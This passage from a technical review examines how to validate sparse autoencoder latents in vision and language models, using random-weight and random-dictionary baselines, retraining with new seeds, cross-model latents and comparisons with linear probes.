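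The edited pairs also showed a problem with wide dictionaries. On CUB, the TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, two of the four SAE designs responded less reliably to edits once they had more than about 1,000 latents, and a third did so only at 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes. This advice may not apply to the dictionary of 65,536 latents that Pach and colleagues used to steer LLaVA, because CUB has only about 6,000 training images and a wide SAE could easily overfit so few.

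### When two interpretability scores disagree

Tests against labels only work for concepts that someone has already labelled. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead adapted Cunningham and colleagues' automatic scoring method from text to images. They cut each image into 16 squares and used LLaVA to caption every square. They then gave a Gemma model the captions for five images, along with a latent's activations, and had it guess the latent's concept and predict its activations in ten other images. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

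Across 27 SAEs, covering three designs, three image encoders and three datasets, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one case reduced it from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carried information about the latents. Sixteen people also attempted the task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Gemma's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 over 14 images, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Two latents are also too few to show that the score can rank a whole dictionary.

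The new score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with reconstruction quality. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is enough to establish that an SAE is interpretable.

A difference in formulas may explain part of the disagreement more simply. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the densest SAE had the highest monosemanticity score and the sparsest had the lowest in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Pach and colleagues found the opposite, as did Jacquier and colleagues. The formula in the early preprint by Pach and colleagues would produce this reversal, because it divides by the number of image pairs and so penalizes latents active on few images. If Chiaburu and colleagues used that formula, their result is weak evidence about the published score.

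Their captions, each describing one-sixteenth of a photograph, can omit whatever the latent responds to. Zhang and colleagues avoided captions by giving the images directly to a large model, but they did not test this procedure on an untrained SAE, where the model might also find plausible names for the images of random latents.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on text. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had lost or never had what training teaches:

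- In one version, random numbers replaced every weight. They had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- A second version did the same but kept the trained word vectors at the input and output.
- A third was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- In the last, the weights were the trained ones but each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. This was meant to be uninterpretable.

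Each latent was scored by having a language model describe it and then judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, latents from the first three versions scored about as well as latents from the trained model, and only those from the last version scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer.

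A model with random weights can give such results because it still responds consistently to words. If the word "serendipitous" always enters the model as the same vector, later layers will usually carry some trace of that vector, and an SAE can learn a latent for the word. The latent is easy to describe and its description predicts its activity well, even though the model never learned anything about serendipity. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any one word is rare, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity.

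One measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. The researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if latents in later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

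This also helps to explain why the SAEs did so badly on chess when the network's weights were random. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare or correspond to any particular token. Whether a knight is still on f3 depends on every move since it got there, and a random network has not been trained to track that.

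The same distinction applies to the findings in other models. A latent for the color yellow or the printed word "MILK" may need little more than a consistent response to the input, so a random image encoder might also have some latents like these. Neither Pach and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on such an encoder. However, Lim and colleagues showed that removing the most active latents for a class sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy on that class. A random encoder could not show this effect, because its accuracy would already be at chance.

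A Llama with random weights would be a useful control for the TD latents. Demircan and colleagues recorded activations at a fixed word or at a comma, so the latents cannot just have detected the current token. But even random attention layers mix in vectors from earlier in the prompt, including the points from recent episodes, and the smoothed TD error depends heavily on those points. If an SAE trained on the random Llama had a latent that correlated with the smoothed TD error at 0.5, the 0.58 from the trained model would be very weak evidence that it had learned to compute TD errors.

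A comparison with an untrained model is less necessary for Kharlapenko and colleagues' task latents, because adding the antonym latent made Gemma more likely to produce the right opposite, which a network with random weights could not do. The same reasoning applies to the direction that made π0.5 complete one particular task.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

An SAE can also be random while the network it describes is not. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced three baselines in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns are held to random values. On activations from real networks, the baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

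| | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can predict a label, and causal editing tests whether changing latents has the intended effect on the model. The result in the third row is the most troubling for SAE research because interventions usually count as stronger evidence than descriptions. It may arise because researchers choose which latents to edit, and with thousands of random directions available, some combination may come close to the change they want.

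Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that such results discredit the scores more than the method. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current evaluations are insufficient to certify an SAE, which leaves open that some SAEs have found real features. The tests with board games and edited photographs both separate learned structure from random structure by a wide margin. Heap and colleagues raise another possible defence, that a random network does perform a simple computation and an SAE may be describing it accurately. This would make the method accurate but less interesting, since people use SAEs to find out what a model has learned.

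A random dictionary also tends to need more latents to describe each token. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned as usual. On layer 11 of the image encoder DINOv2, these SAEs used 389 latents per token and left 10.7% of the variance unexplained. Ordinary SAEs of the same size used 76 latents per token and left 4.5% unexplained.

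Comparisons with random dictionaries matter most when researchers searched for or tuned a combination of latents. Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned task vectors by tuning the weights of many latents, but they kept the trained dictionary. Repeating this with random directions would show how much of the method's success depends on what the SAE learned. The same test would suit the 32 latents that together steered π0.5. Ferrando and colleagues ran a related control on Gemma 3's image encoder and found that steering with random directions gave much worse names than steering with the latents' own directions.

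### Training the SAE again

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ just because their weights were initialized with different random seeds. If a latent represents something the network uses, it should reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Li cites them as finding that many latents in one SAE have no close counterpart in the other.

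Two latents with similar directions can still be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what happens when someone ablates them. For each latent, Li subtracted its contribution at every image position, recorded the change in the encoder's final output, then did the same with its partner from another SAE. The error is

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

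with both squared lengths summed over many images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half as long as the first change.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li paired each sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a pair counts as similar if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder weights.

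| Encoder and layer | Latents | Active per token | Similar pairs | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 similar pairs failed, so similar weights do not guarantee a similar effect. Another comparison takes less compute because it looks at what the two latents add at their own layer, without running the rest of the encoder. It predicted the result correctly for about 99% of pairs. It multiplies the agreement between the directions by the agreement between the activations, and also accounts for the strength of the activations. Li added this comparison after seeing the main results, but it remained accurate on new images and on a second sample of latents.

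None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the partner came from an SAE with random directions. These pairs were almost bound to fail, because even if two latents are active in exactly the same places, their directions need a cosine similarity of about 0.87 for the error at their own layer to be as low as 0.25. Among 6,144 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction will typically have a similarity of about 0.15. The control confirms that passing is not easy, but it can't show why so many trained latents fail.

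Splitting doesn't seem to be the main reason. If one SAE had a latent for parrots and the other had separate latents for red and green parrots, combining the red and green latents should reproduce the parrot latent's effect. Li replaced each latent with up to eight from the other SAE, which added at most five passes per setting. A weighted sum of all of the other SAE's latents added between 41 and 62.

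Width affected the pass rate in a preliminary setting at layer 11 of DINOv2, where SAEs with 6,144 latents passed on 41% of pairs, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. The amount of training data may matter too. Li used only 4,000 images, while Pach and colleagues used all of ImageNet, so the pass rates may be lower than larger training sets would give.

Among the image studies, the closest equivalent is by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who compared directions across five SAEs on SigLIP2 and found that the most active latents recurred while most of the rest did not. Li's results suggest that some recurring latents could still differ in effect. Jacquier and colleagues averaged their monosemanticity scores over three seeds, which guards against a lucky run but doesn't show whether the same latents recurred, because different sets of latents could have the same average score.

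When Jin and colleagues followed up with a second SAE on π0.5, they found a much smaller effect on how high the robot arm lifted a bowl. They had also changed the starting positions, so the different seed may not be the cause.

The evidence for the TD latents comes from one SAE per block. Retraining would take little compute, since the SAEs for the Two-Step Task were trained on so little data. Researchers could then apply Li's test directly, by checking whether ablating the new SAE's best match for the TD error changes Llama's choices in the same way as ablating the latent in block 34. For Gemma's task latents, this test would be most useful where several latents seem to have the same function. Another SAE might split antonym detection among its latents differently and still support the same account of how detection leads to execution.

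Li also planned to test whether latents that pass keep their names, but the available object labels covered too few latents to do so. A latent whose effect recurs could still have the wrong label in both SAEs.

### Latents shared by different vision models

A feature that appears in several independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Li's method cannot directly test whether a feature recurs across models, because a direction in DINOv2 has no counterpart in SigLIP to compare it with. Thasarathan and colleagues instead trained a single SAE, which they call a Universal SAE, on several vision models together. Li points out that the shared latents align the models' concepts by construction.

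This is useful for comparing models, but it has the same weakness as SAVERA, which rewarded latents for responding alike to images and text. Training one SAE to describe several models with a single set of latents favours latents that suit them all. Training a separate SAE on each model and then matching latents by the images that activate them would be a stricter test. Pach and colleagues found high-scoring latents in CLIP, SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, which shows that SAEs work on all four, but those latents could represent different things in each model.

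### Latents against labelled probes

When researchers know what they are looking for, a linear probe usually detects it better than an SAE does. On chess boards, the probe scored 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best SAE. On CUB, all of Klotz and colleagues' SAEs scored well below probes trained on the same vectors. For text, Kantamneni and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues cite, found that SAE latents gave classifiers no advantage.

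Part of the gap is unsurprising, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, without labels for the information that will later be tested. The gap still matters for monitoring models, since information that a probe can recover may not appear in any latent.

Zhou's study of building sites is the clearest equivalent among the image findings. A probe could usually tell a near worker from a far one, even though the best latent barely beat chance. But the probe failed on ordinary photographs, so a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model has a general concept either. Karvonen and colleagues don't report a probe score for the chess model with random weights. That score would show how much of the 0.98 a probe could get from traces of recent moves alone.

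For steering, the equivalent of a probe is a direction calculated from labelled examples. Grant and colleagues compared such a direction with SAE latents on π0.5, and a version built from 32 latents kept much of the full direction's effect. Kharlapenko and colleagues' task vectors are also directions of this kind. In both cases the labelled direction could steer the model without an SAE, and the latents broke it into parts that someone could examine. Demircan and colleagues didn't compare their latents with a probe, so a probe might find a much better signal for TD error in Llama than any single latent.

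How well a few latents can replace a probe also depends on how the SAE was trained. Jacquier and colleagues tried a second penalty that concentrates each image's activity in fewer latents, and it improved classifiers limited to a few latents. It raised the monosemanticity score less than their first penalty did, so the SAE with the highest score isn't necessarily the one with the most useful latents for classification.
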